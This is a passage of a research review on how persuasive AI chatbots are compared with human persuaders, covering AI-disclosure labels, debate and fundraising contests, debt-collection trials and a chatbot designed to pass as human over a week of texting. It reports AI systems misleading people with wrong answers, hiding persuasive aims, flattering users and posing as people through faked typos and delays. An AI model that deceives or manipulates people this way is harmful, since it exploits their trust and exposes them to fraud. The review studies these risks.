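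In two experiments closer to real conversation, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and most chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a partner, said which kind it was, and let the two text for five minutes. Only people who had wanted an AI rated it above the humans for empathy and enjoyment. Among those who had wanted a human, the AI and the human listeners got similar ratings, though people were somewhat more satisfied with the AI. Another language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic in both groups, so the difference probably lay in how people received them. Since everyone knew what their partner was, the study cannot measure the effect of knowing whether a partner is a machine. But it shows that people can rate a chatbot as highly as an untrained stranger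 after a live exchange, even when they know it is a chatbot.

### Why an argument may survive the label

Labels have had much less effect on political persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies. The message moved support by 9.7 points on average. Attributing it to an expert AI instead of a human expert reduced that effect by about one point, with a confidence interval from a 2.9-point decrease to a 0.8-point increase. Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the label made so little difference.

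One likely reason is that people can judge an argument without knowing much about its author. Whether a new bus lane would shorten journeys doesn't depend on who makes the claim. But if a stranger writes that her father's illness frightened her too, her message is comforting only if that really happened. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI label has little effect on how persuasive factual, logical messages are, but might matter more for personal appeals.

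In some studies, nearly all participants also knew they were talking to an AI without being told. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the kind of notice that the European Union's AI Act has required since August 2026. A chatbot argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults, and support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, recognised that they had talked to an AI. The result is therefore evidence about notices on obvious chatbots, and reveals little about how someone reacts after thinking the partner is human and then learning otherwise.

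The same limit probably applies to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. Even on this emotional topic, a banner disclosing that the chatbot was an AI had no significant effect on how people saw it. Stronger warnings, which described the flattery and its effects, made the chatbot seem less objective but did not make people feel less understood or cared for.

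Knowing a persuader's aims can matter more than knowing it is a machine. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive aim, the shift in support fell to 6.3 points. Participants also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly reports that people found a model less persuasive after being warned that it was politically biased.

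There are exceptions to the finding that labelling an argument as an AI's doesn't weaken it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of older work, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. People can be moved by an argument they judge unpersuasive, but a more recent study measured changes in belief. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot debated COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when people knew the partner was an AI and by 13.8 when they thought it was human. The researchers had predicted the reverse because they expected people to lose less face in front of a machine. But participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which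 may explain part of the difference.

That comparison could have exaggerated the human label's advantage, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human. The excluded people had similar starting beliefs, but suspicious people may also be harder to persuade, and similarly suspicious people stayed in the AI-label group. An earlier experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method on conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no meaningful label effect. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because health feels more personal, or because people have since become warier of chatbots.

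It is plausible that an AI label weakens emotional bonds more than it weakens arguments, but no experiment reviewed here has tested this directly. A direct test would apply the same label to an emotional exchange and a factual one, with comparable participants who would otherwise believe their partner was human. The label's effect on closeness is modest, and Ballot and colleagues' result suggests that arguments can also become less persuasive when people care who is making them.

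### Is this a general pattern?

The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues offers little evidence that people usually feel closer to machines than to people. Its studies date from 2003 to 2024, and in some, a person secretly operated the artificial partner. Negative numbers in the table show how many standard deviations lower the response to the artificial partner was.

| Response to the partner | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
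|---|---|---|
| Generosity and helping | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Liking | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Rapport, empathy and similar qualities | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.09 |
| Trust, as reported | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust, as shown by behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

People in the meta-analysis generally revealed about as much to a human as to a machine, which is a reason for caution about the explanation that Kleinert and colleagues propose. Kleinert and colleagues' own participants revealed slightly more to the AI, but most people in the meta-analysis were talking to older systems, and often knew they were talking to a machine.

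The row for rapport and empathy combines two very different results. In studies where people only imagined an interaction, from a written description, they rated the artificial partner 0.71 standard deviations lower than a human one. In studies where they interacted with a partner, they rated the artificial one 0.08 standard deviations higher, which was not a significant difference. The gap in liking was also small and not significant in studies centred on conversation, but large in games and customer service. People asked to imagine talking to a machine may therefore underestimate how well they would get on with it.

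## Can chatbots out-persuade expert humans?

Chatbots can out-persuade expert humans in short text conversations with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed opinions about policy more than champion debaters did, and raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the best debaters. This result is relevant to long emotional conversations because a chatbot posing as a person has to write within similar limits.

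### Earlier contests

The first comparisons with experts used one-off messages. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about divisive American issues on 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. But a persuader can't respond to objections in a one-off message, so researchers turned to live conversation.

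In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. Each person defended a randomly assigned side of a proposition, such as that students should wear uniforms, and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half the debates, one side saw the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

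When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they faced another person without them. The researchers also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. The second figure follows from the first, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644.

Neither figure is the share of people who changed their minds. Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no significant lead (p = 0.30).

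The original article also concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal details than without them, but this conclusion rested on a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) raises the p-value for this comparison from 0.04 to 0.07, which is not statistically significant. GPT-4 with personal details was still more persuasive than people, but the details may not be the reason.

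The human opponents were an easy standard to beat, because they were online recruits who had a few minutes to defend a randomly assigned side. In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal details, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Part of GPT-4's lead may therefore have come from hardening its opponents' opinions less than humans did.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned a reward for correct answers. A persuader argued for an assigned answer to each question, right or wrong. As an incentive, human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time with a human.

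Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger when the task was to mislead. Quiz takers accepted 45.7% of Claude's wrong answers, compared with 35.4% of the humans'. But people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer would have chosen it anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, and the humans' lowered it by 7.8.

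Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to roughly four by the tenth question. The human persuaders' success stayed level. Most of the fall in Claude's lead came on questions where it argued for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers complied with Claude less often after they had remained confident in a right answer while it argued for the wrong one (60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise). The same experience with human persuaders made almost no difference.

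The researchers infer that people learned to discount Claude after catching it out, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. People may also have tired of Claude's phrasing, which another model judged much more repetitive than the humans'. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model tested in a follow-up, started with a smaller lead that shrank in a similar way, and it had no significant lead overall.

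A quiz taker who knows the right answer can notice within minutes that a persuader is arguing for a wrong one. Someone texting an invented friend can check much less of what they are told, so the chatbot's advantage may not decline in the same way there. The decline is still a reason not to assume that a chatbot's early advantage will last.

### Debaters, fundraisers and crowd workers

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger human opponents. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The first three concerned ten British policy proposals, such as returning the Parthenon Marbles or banning social media for under-16s. The persuadee and the persuader took turns writing, up to ten times. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok,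 all instructed to persuade by supplying information.

The ordinary laypeople were online workers paid £12 an hour. To find more persuasive ones, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would argue about, had three weeks' notice and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could also win up to £1,000.

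| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with the control (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

Skill clearly mattered, because the debaters moved opinions almost twice as far as ordinary laypeople did, but the AI moved them about one and a half times as far as the debaters. The canvassers had held thousands of conversations but did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because they were used to talking rather than typing.

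Some individuals might be far more persuasive than the average, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, four below the AI's. Because nobody had enough conversations for a precise estimate, the statistical model pulled each person's result towards the group average, which makes outstanding performers harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (43 debaters have two each) were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

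The AI led on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who began less favourable to the proposal (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of starting attitudes, 3.7 at the 75th). This is probably in part because people who already agree have less room to move. In the first two experiments, people with an AI partner were less likely to drop out than people with a human one, but the AI still led when the researchers allowed for the pattern of dropouts least favourable to it.

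### Two attempts to close the gap

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

After the coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained more facts. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say the lead narrowed from 6.0 points, but that figure uses the AI's results from the first experiment alone, while the 4.6 in the table pools three experiments. About half of the narrowing they report came from the AI scoring lower the second time.

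The other attempt limited the AI's speed and message length. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second, the researchers made some AI persuaders wait about as long as a debater would and write messages of about 51 words on average.

Models follow word limits only loosely, so each day the researchers set a new target:

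target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its overall average back to 51.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one.

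Tying with coached champions is still a strong result, since it puts the restricted AI about five points ahead of ordinary laypeople, though that compares groups from different experiments. The researchers changed message length and delay together, so it's unclear which mattered more. Length seems more likely, because the number of turns was capped and shorter messages meant less content overall.

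The chat platform also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Someone arguing on an ordinary messaging app could paste in prepared answers, which might narrow the gap.

The restricted AI's results are probably the better indication of how persuasive a chatbot posing as a human would be. Nobody asked persuadees to guess whether their partner was human, but few people would believe that a person had written 294 words in under a second. Persuadees rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted one. Like the agent in the week-long texting study, a disguised chatbot has to write short, delayed messages, so it loses much of what put the AI ahead of the experts. It can still write at any hour and to many people at once.

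### Did the AI win by packing in facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text mattered because it contained more facts. They used software to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation (its claim density). The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12.

Across the groups in the first two experiments, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so doubling the claims from 3 to 6 was associated with about the same gain as doubling them from 15 to 30. When the researchers excluded the restricted AI and compared conversations with equal numbers of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans.

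Persuadees' ratings support the same conclusion. Restricting the AI took about 11.8 points each off their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by just over half as much.

But the 89% describes group averages, which usually fit a trend far more closely than individual conversations do. Only four of those groups were human. The groups with more claims also differed in other ways that could matter, such as fluency and debating skill, and the researchers never varied the number of claims alone.

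The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters doesn't fit the explanation well. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies roughly 4.6 in total. The unrestricted AI made eight times as many and led by 4.1 points, or about 1.4 points for each doubling of claims. At that rate the restricted AI, which made 2.6 times as many claims as the debaters, should have led by nearly two points. It had no lead, and the confidence interval for the difference just excludes two points. The debaters seem to have persuaded more per claim. When the researchers included the restricted AI in their comparison at equal claim density, the estimate favoured humans by 1.4 points, though this was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

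Earlier experiments also suggest that length doesn't fully explain chatbots' persuasiveness. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 did well against people even though it wrote less than they did. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, but word count no longer significantly explained Claude's lead once Liu and colleagues accounted for other features of the writing. Claude's heavier use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did help explain its lead, which suggests that sounding certain helped.

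If facts are what persuades people, that may be reassuring, but even a checkable claim can be false. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who calls the role of facts good news for human reasonableness. In the policy experiments, however, some models were more accurate than the humans and others were much less accurate. A fraudster can also invent facts that the victim has no practical way to check, such as a profitable trade last week.

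### Asking for money

Persuadees can change their opinion without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each one a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, persuadees chatted for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, or had a control conversation.

The canvassers had an advantage in experience. Their firm had raised £824,297 for this charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to persuade only by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

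Compared with the control conversation, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points, or about 7 pence. These figures come from the November 2026 version. The June version put the effects at 17.2 and 6.4 points and described the AI as nearly three times as effective. In the June analysis, six more people in every hundred gave something after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave donated larger amounts. The canvassers' effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

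The donation result is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because people gave up money they could have kept. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans on both opinions and actions, which there was no reason to expect from the earlier petition experiments. The two advantages may have different causes, since Claude's instructions differed between the donation study and the policy arguments.

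But the stakes were very low. The firm's real donors had given an average of £36.50 each, and participants were deciding about a bonus they had just received, not their savings. The canvassers also had to work by text, and it might be more awkward to refuse someone you can see or hear.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back for an unplanned follow-up survey. The median time since the conversation was ten months for the first two experiments and about five months for the canvasser experiments. The effects on attitudes had mostly faded, whether the persuader had been an AI or a human. Participants from the donation study received another £1, and the researchers detected no remaining effect on how much they gave.

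So the AI's advantage was mainly in immediate influence. That could make a conversation months before an election nearly useless to a political campaign. For a fraudster, the effect doesn't need to last nearly as long, because a later change of heart can't undo a bank transfer. Romance-baiting also relies on repeated conversations. This follow-up could not test whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or add to it, because participants had no further contact with their persuaders.

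### Stories, listening and empathy

Policy arguments seem to suit language models because they are trained on so much text, but humans might be more persuasive when feelings are involved. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 relied on logic and factual knowledge, while humans told more stories, expressed more support and trust, and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent.

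Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI still out-persuaded experts who relied on stories and listening. They had not assigned persuaders to that style at random, so the experts may have turned to stories when they knew less about a policy or when the conversation was going badly. The result counts against the idea that the experts lost only because they competed with the AI on facts, but it doesn't show how well the best human storytellers would do.

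In the donation study, persuadees rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They also rated it higher on all 14 statements about how it tried to persuade them. These covered seven strategies, including emotional appeals and small steps towards a commitment. Claude's instructions mentioned only one of the seven. It may have used the others unprompted, or people who liked the conversation may have given it high marks for everything. In the second case, the empathy rating partly reflects general approval.

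The length of the AI's replies may also have made it seem more understanding. Persuadees felt 6.8 points less understood by the restricted AI than by the unrestricted one. A 50-word reply can't respond to everything a person has said, as a long one can. Many short messages, like those in the week-long texting study, may have a similar effect to a long reply.

UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 33 participants pretended to be considering a lifestyle change, such as going vegan or attending graduate school. GPT-4 was more persuasive and wrote more, but the human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the participant, which is part of listening. This is weak evidence because the study was small and the participants were only pretending to make a decision. Good listening may also do more for trust than for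 persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a field experiment in which careful, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations any more persuasive.

None of these experiments tested the effect of an emotional bond. The persuader had about ten minutes, and the persuadee had no reason to expect to hear from them again. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The policy experiments mostly measured persuasion, whereas romance-baiting depends on manipulation, since the victim trusts the advice because of a friendship that doesn't exist. The quiz was closer to fraud in that Claude misled people about facts better than paid humans did, but the quiz takers had no attachment to Claude.

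### Strangers, small stakes and the outside world

Every human expert in these contests was a stranger to the person they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. A friend or family doctor starts with credibility that is hard to build quickly through text. Real scammers usually start as strangers too, so this limitation matters less in the first days of a fraud than in later weeks, when the victim regards the scammer as a friend.

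The conversations were also typed, and voice or physical presence might favour human persuaders. The researchers cite evidence that video is only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, but watching a recorded message is different from talking to someone in person. Participants received payment for their time, and outside a study many people would never start the chat or would leave well before the fourteenth minute.

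Some commentators think these obstacles explain why AI persuasion is hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats the best humans in studies but argues that nothing similar has appeared outside them, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view but qualifies it with "probably". The lack of evidence is more informative about elections, where many people are looking for it, than about private messages, which outsiders rarely see and which fraud victims may be too ashamed to report.

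A better test of real-world persuasion would compare AI with professionals when people's own money or debts are at stake. The debt-collection trial did this, by phone rather than text, and the human callers outperformed the AI.

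## When do people still persuade better than machines?

In two comparisons at a large Chinese online lender, Choi and colleagues found that professional callers collected more overdue debt than a scripted AI with an obviously synthetic voice. In other field experiments, where people didn't know they were dealing with AI, the AI sometimes matched or beat human workers.

### What the AI caller could do

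The study covers debts that entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022, so nearly all of them predate ChatGPT. The AI caller confirmed the borrower's name, stated the overdue amount and asked for payment within two hours. It then sorted the borrower's answer into a category, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or claiming to have paid already, and gave the scripted reply. If a borrower shouted or said something that fitted no category, it ended the call. It used the same scripts however late the debt was.

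Human callers also had templates but, unlike the machine, could depart from them. The result is therefore about an older technology than the language models in the texting studies.

### Two comparisons

The first comparison relies on a rule for borrowers who had been late before. If they still owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less, the lender left the debt with AI callers almost permanently. Human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day overdue. Someone who still owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a sudden jump in repayment at 300 yuan probably comes from the change of caller. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Choi and colleagues checked that borrowers just above and below the cutoff had similar credit scores, ages and education.

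In the early days, this comparison understates the difference between humans and AI, because about 80% of the debts just above the line also started with AI callers. From day 6, humans handled all of those debts.

The second comparison is a randomised experiment on 147,424 larger debts. Each month, the lender randomly picked 10% of the borrowers who were late for the second time. Calls begin on the second day overdue. Half of these borrowers heard only from humans, while the other half heard from AI on days 2 to 5 and from humans after that.

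The table shows how much the lender had collected by each date, as a percentage of the amount overdue. Later payments count for slightly less, because the lender could have lent the money out again.

| Days overdue | Just above 300 yuan, humans by day 6 | Shortfall just below 300 yuan, AI only (pp) | Larger debts, humans only | Shortfall with AI on days 2 to 5 (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6% | 3.8 | 26.8% | 8.8 |
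| 5 | 46.8% | 5.0 | 51.0% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 65.8% | 7.8 | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 82.4% | 9.2 | 74.1% | 0.8 |
| 90 | 86.4% | 6.5 | 79.0% | 0.7 |
| 360 | 87.5% | 4.6 | 80.9% | 0.7 |

On small debts, the AI fell further behind for about a month and then recovered half of the lost ground. It kept calling almost twice a day all year, while the human callers called less often as time went on. On larger debts, humans closed most of the gap within five days of taking over. The 0.7-point gap that remained after a year is the "1% less" in Choi and colleagues' abstract, since 0.7 is about 1% of 80.9.

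### Did the AI do lasting damage?

Choi and colleagues think the AI calls alienated borrowers from the lender. Of the borrowers who first heard from AI, 62.7% missed their next payment, compared with 60.4% of those who heard only from humans. A year later, the difference was still 1.3 percentage points.

The later missed payments may have a simpler explanation. The lender normally kept borrowers in the same group, so when those in the AI group paid up and then fell behind again, AI also called them first the next time. They may have learned that being a few days late brought only automated calls.

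Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start has lasting effects by looking at borrowers whose first call came from a human at the weekend, when calls work less well. These borrowers were up to 1.7 points behind in the first few days but soon caught up. The same was true of borrowers first assigned to inexperienced callers. Choi and colleagues conclude that AI contact seems uniquely damaging, but they call the evidence only suggestive because even these weaker human calls worked far better than the AI's. The test also had little chance of finding a lasting effect. About 6% of the AI's day-5 shortfall remained after a year. If the same share of a 1.7-point gap remained, it would be about 0.1 points, which is too small for the study to detect.

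### Promises to a machine

Both kinds of caller tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Choi and colleagues compared the first call that each borrower answered on day 2 of the randomised experiment.

| | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who promised to pay | 44.2% | 65.0% |
| Paid the same day after promising | 34.4% | 53.9% |
| Paid the same day without promising | 21.7% | 27.9% |
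| Paid the same day, all borrowers | 27.3% | 44.8% |

The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine than by one to a person. Earlier research found that people dislike breaking promises, but they may not think they owe a machine anything, and may be less ashamed of breaking a promise to it.

The number of promises accounts for only a small part of the difference. If the AI had obtained promises from 65% of borrowers, and borrowers had then paid at the same rates as before, the share paying that day would have been

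0.65 × 34.4 + 0.35 × 21.7 ≈ 30.0%.

That is less than three points above the actual 27.3%. Borrowers' behavior after promising matters more, which fits the researchers' explanation. But borrowers chose whether to promise, so those who promised a human may have differed from those who promised the AI.

The AI also recorded some promises that nobody had made. An assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as containing a promise and found none in 16 of them. If the borrowers wrongly marked as promising paid at the same rate as others who hadn't promised, about 37% of those who did promise paid that day, still far below 54%.

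A harder problem is that human callers followed up on promises to pay sooner. Same-day follow-up calls typically came after about 95 minutes from humans and 214 minutes from the AI. In the first 15 minutes after the initial call, about as many borrowers paid the AI as paid a human, and the gap opened over the following hours. That gap could reflect a sense of obligation or simply the humans' earlier follow-up calls. Human callers who followed up faster did not collect significantly more, but the fastest and slowest groups differed by only 19 minutes, so this doesn't show that a two-hour difference has no effect.

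### What the debt data can separate

Some of the humans' lead came from putting pressure on people the borrowers knew. Borrowers had listed emergency contacts, usually parents or colleagues, and by day 4 human callers were phoning these contacts much more often than the AI was. From April 2022 the lender banned such calls before day 5. Through day 4, the AI trailed by 13.3 points before the ban and 9.4 points after it, so these calls may account for more than a quarter of the earlier gap. Humans also left less time between calls, which the researchers estimate explains 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap on day 2.

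AI and human calls were about equally likely to end within ten seconds, so borrowers weren't simply hanging up on the machine. But the human conversations lasted 47 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the AI's. Software upgrades, mainly to speech recognition, raised the AI's five-day collections by about 3 points, but humans stayed well ahead. This suggests that understanding borrowers better was not enough to close the gap, though it doesn't show how an AI caller that could write its own replies would have done.

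Both kinds of caller asked for the same money, so the size of the request cannot explain the result by itself. It could still matter if people need more persuasion to pay larger sums and the AI was worse at providing it. In support of this idea, the AI's early shortfall was generally bigger on larger overdue amounts. On small debts, its shortfall after a year was only about 2 points among borrowers with good credit scores, who may have needed little more than a reminder. AI beat professional canvassers in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the sums there were far smaller.

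Every AI call combined a synthetic voice, a fixed script, and a borrower who knew the caller was a machine, so the effects of the three cannot be separated with this data.

### When people don't know it is a machine

An older sales experiment suggests that people are much harder to persuade when they know they are talking to a machine. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to structured sales calls from humans or voice bots. The bots were scripted and predated language models, but when they did not identify themselves, they sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, according to a summary in *Selling in the Wild* (2026). However, the bots were offering a loan renewal, which is easier to accept than a demand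 for repayment.

Humans are not always better at debt collection. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, Fang, Chang and colleagues report two randomised experiments with a loan-collection firm whose AI did not disclose that it was an AI. It collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when instructed to be pleasant to borrowers who were slightly late and to show negative emotion to repeat offenders. When the instructions did not suit the borrower, the AI still followed them rigidly and therefore did worse than the humans.

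People will make a costly, morally loaded payment at an AI's request, at least when nobody has told them it is an AI. Fang and colleagues' results fit the idea that people feel less obligation to a machine when they know it is one, but the two lenders' systems probably differed in other ways too. If the idea is right, a chatbot posing as a friend would avoid this disadvantage for as long as the victim believed the friend was real.

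### Feeling judged

Human debt collectors may be effective partly because of shame. In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) had 3,514 people, mostly in Europe, read a scripted phone call and imagine being the debtor. Half read a version with a human representative, and the rest read one with an AI assistant. In the script, the debtor calls about an unpaid €89.99 bill for headphones and agrees to pay in instalments. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt-collection company.

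| Rating from 1 to 5 | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma, such as feeling judged | 2.40 | 2.09 |
| Empathy | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Trust in the information | 4.23 | 4.23 |

Participants felt more judged by the human than by the AI, as we would expect from Choi and colleagues' explanation, but were no more willing to pay. Neither finding is strong evidence about real debtors. The human representative said the debtor should have got in touch earlier, whereas the AI thanked the debtor for being honest, so the wording could have caused the extra stigma. The human version also began with ten minutes on hold, compared with ten seconds in the AI version. And because participants owed no real money, they could promise to pay without having to do so.

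### Language models on the phone

Later experiments suggest that language models can persuade by voice, though these experiments included no human persuaders. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a model that spoke aloud changed opinions more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part and they could also read a transcript. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a model about the merits of feminism. Even a version not told to take a side shifted opinions in favour of feminism. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents talked about politics by phone with 4,300 people, and male and female voices were equally persuasive overall.

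A much larger trial did compare AI voices with people, but in job interviews. Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human recruiter or an AI interviewer. *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring retention in customer service jobs* identifies the AI interviewer as a language model with voice input and output. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. This shows that a modern voice system can hold a useful conversation with people who want something from it, but the trial didn't test whether such a system can get money from people who would rather not pay.

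Companies already use language models to collect debts, but the published results don't show whether they beat humans. *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* (Cline, 2026) reports that a South African firm's AI agent made more than 1.8 million calls in one month and collected almost 7 million rand. Without a comparable group of debts handled by people, we can't tell how much human callers would have collected, or how much debtors would have paid anyway.

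A newer model may not be allowed to argue with debtors either. In *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) built a Thai debt-collection agent on a language model but let it speak only approved sentences, so that it would follow the legal procedure. They tested how well it followed that procedure but not how much borrowers repaid.

A better trial would give a language model a natural voice, let it choose its words within the law, and tell a random subset of borrowers that it is an AI. Comparing those borrowers with the rest would isolate the effect of knowing this. Comparing the model with human callers who made the same number of calls at the same intervals would show whether people still have an advantage once the machine can hold a proper conversation.

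## Which design choices make a chatbot more persuasive?

The agent in the week-long texting study combined so many features that its lead over the human partners doesn't show which ones mattered. Other researchers have changed one feature at a time, though mostly in conversations lasting minutes. Telling a model to supply facts makes it better at changing opinions, but not at getting people to act. Warmth makes people feel closer to a chatbot, and a chatbot that hints it has left something unsaid keeps them talking after they say goodbye.

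### What each part of the texting agent was for

Gressel and colleagues designed the agent around the things that would have given a bare language model away.

| Weakness of a bare model | What the researchers added |
|---|---|
| It can take in only a limited amount of text and doesn't know that a new day has begun | A summary of each earlier day, the last 20 messages and a new agenda every morning |
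| It replies at once, in long and faultless blocks | Short bursts, looser punctuation, small typos, emoji reactions and delays |
| It never writes first | A check-in after a long silence, unless the participant had signed off |
| It is too consistent and logical to pass for a person | A stable backstory and personality, with quirks and lapses |

A second model, GPT-4o, wrote the daily summaries. Summaries always omit details, which may be why the agent forgot a participant's name. The persona wrote 10 to 30 words at a time, showed deep interest in the participant's life and revealed more about itself over the week.

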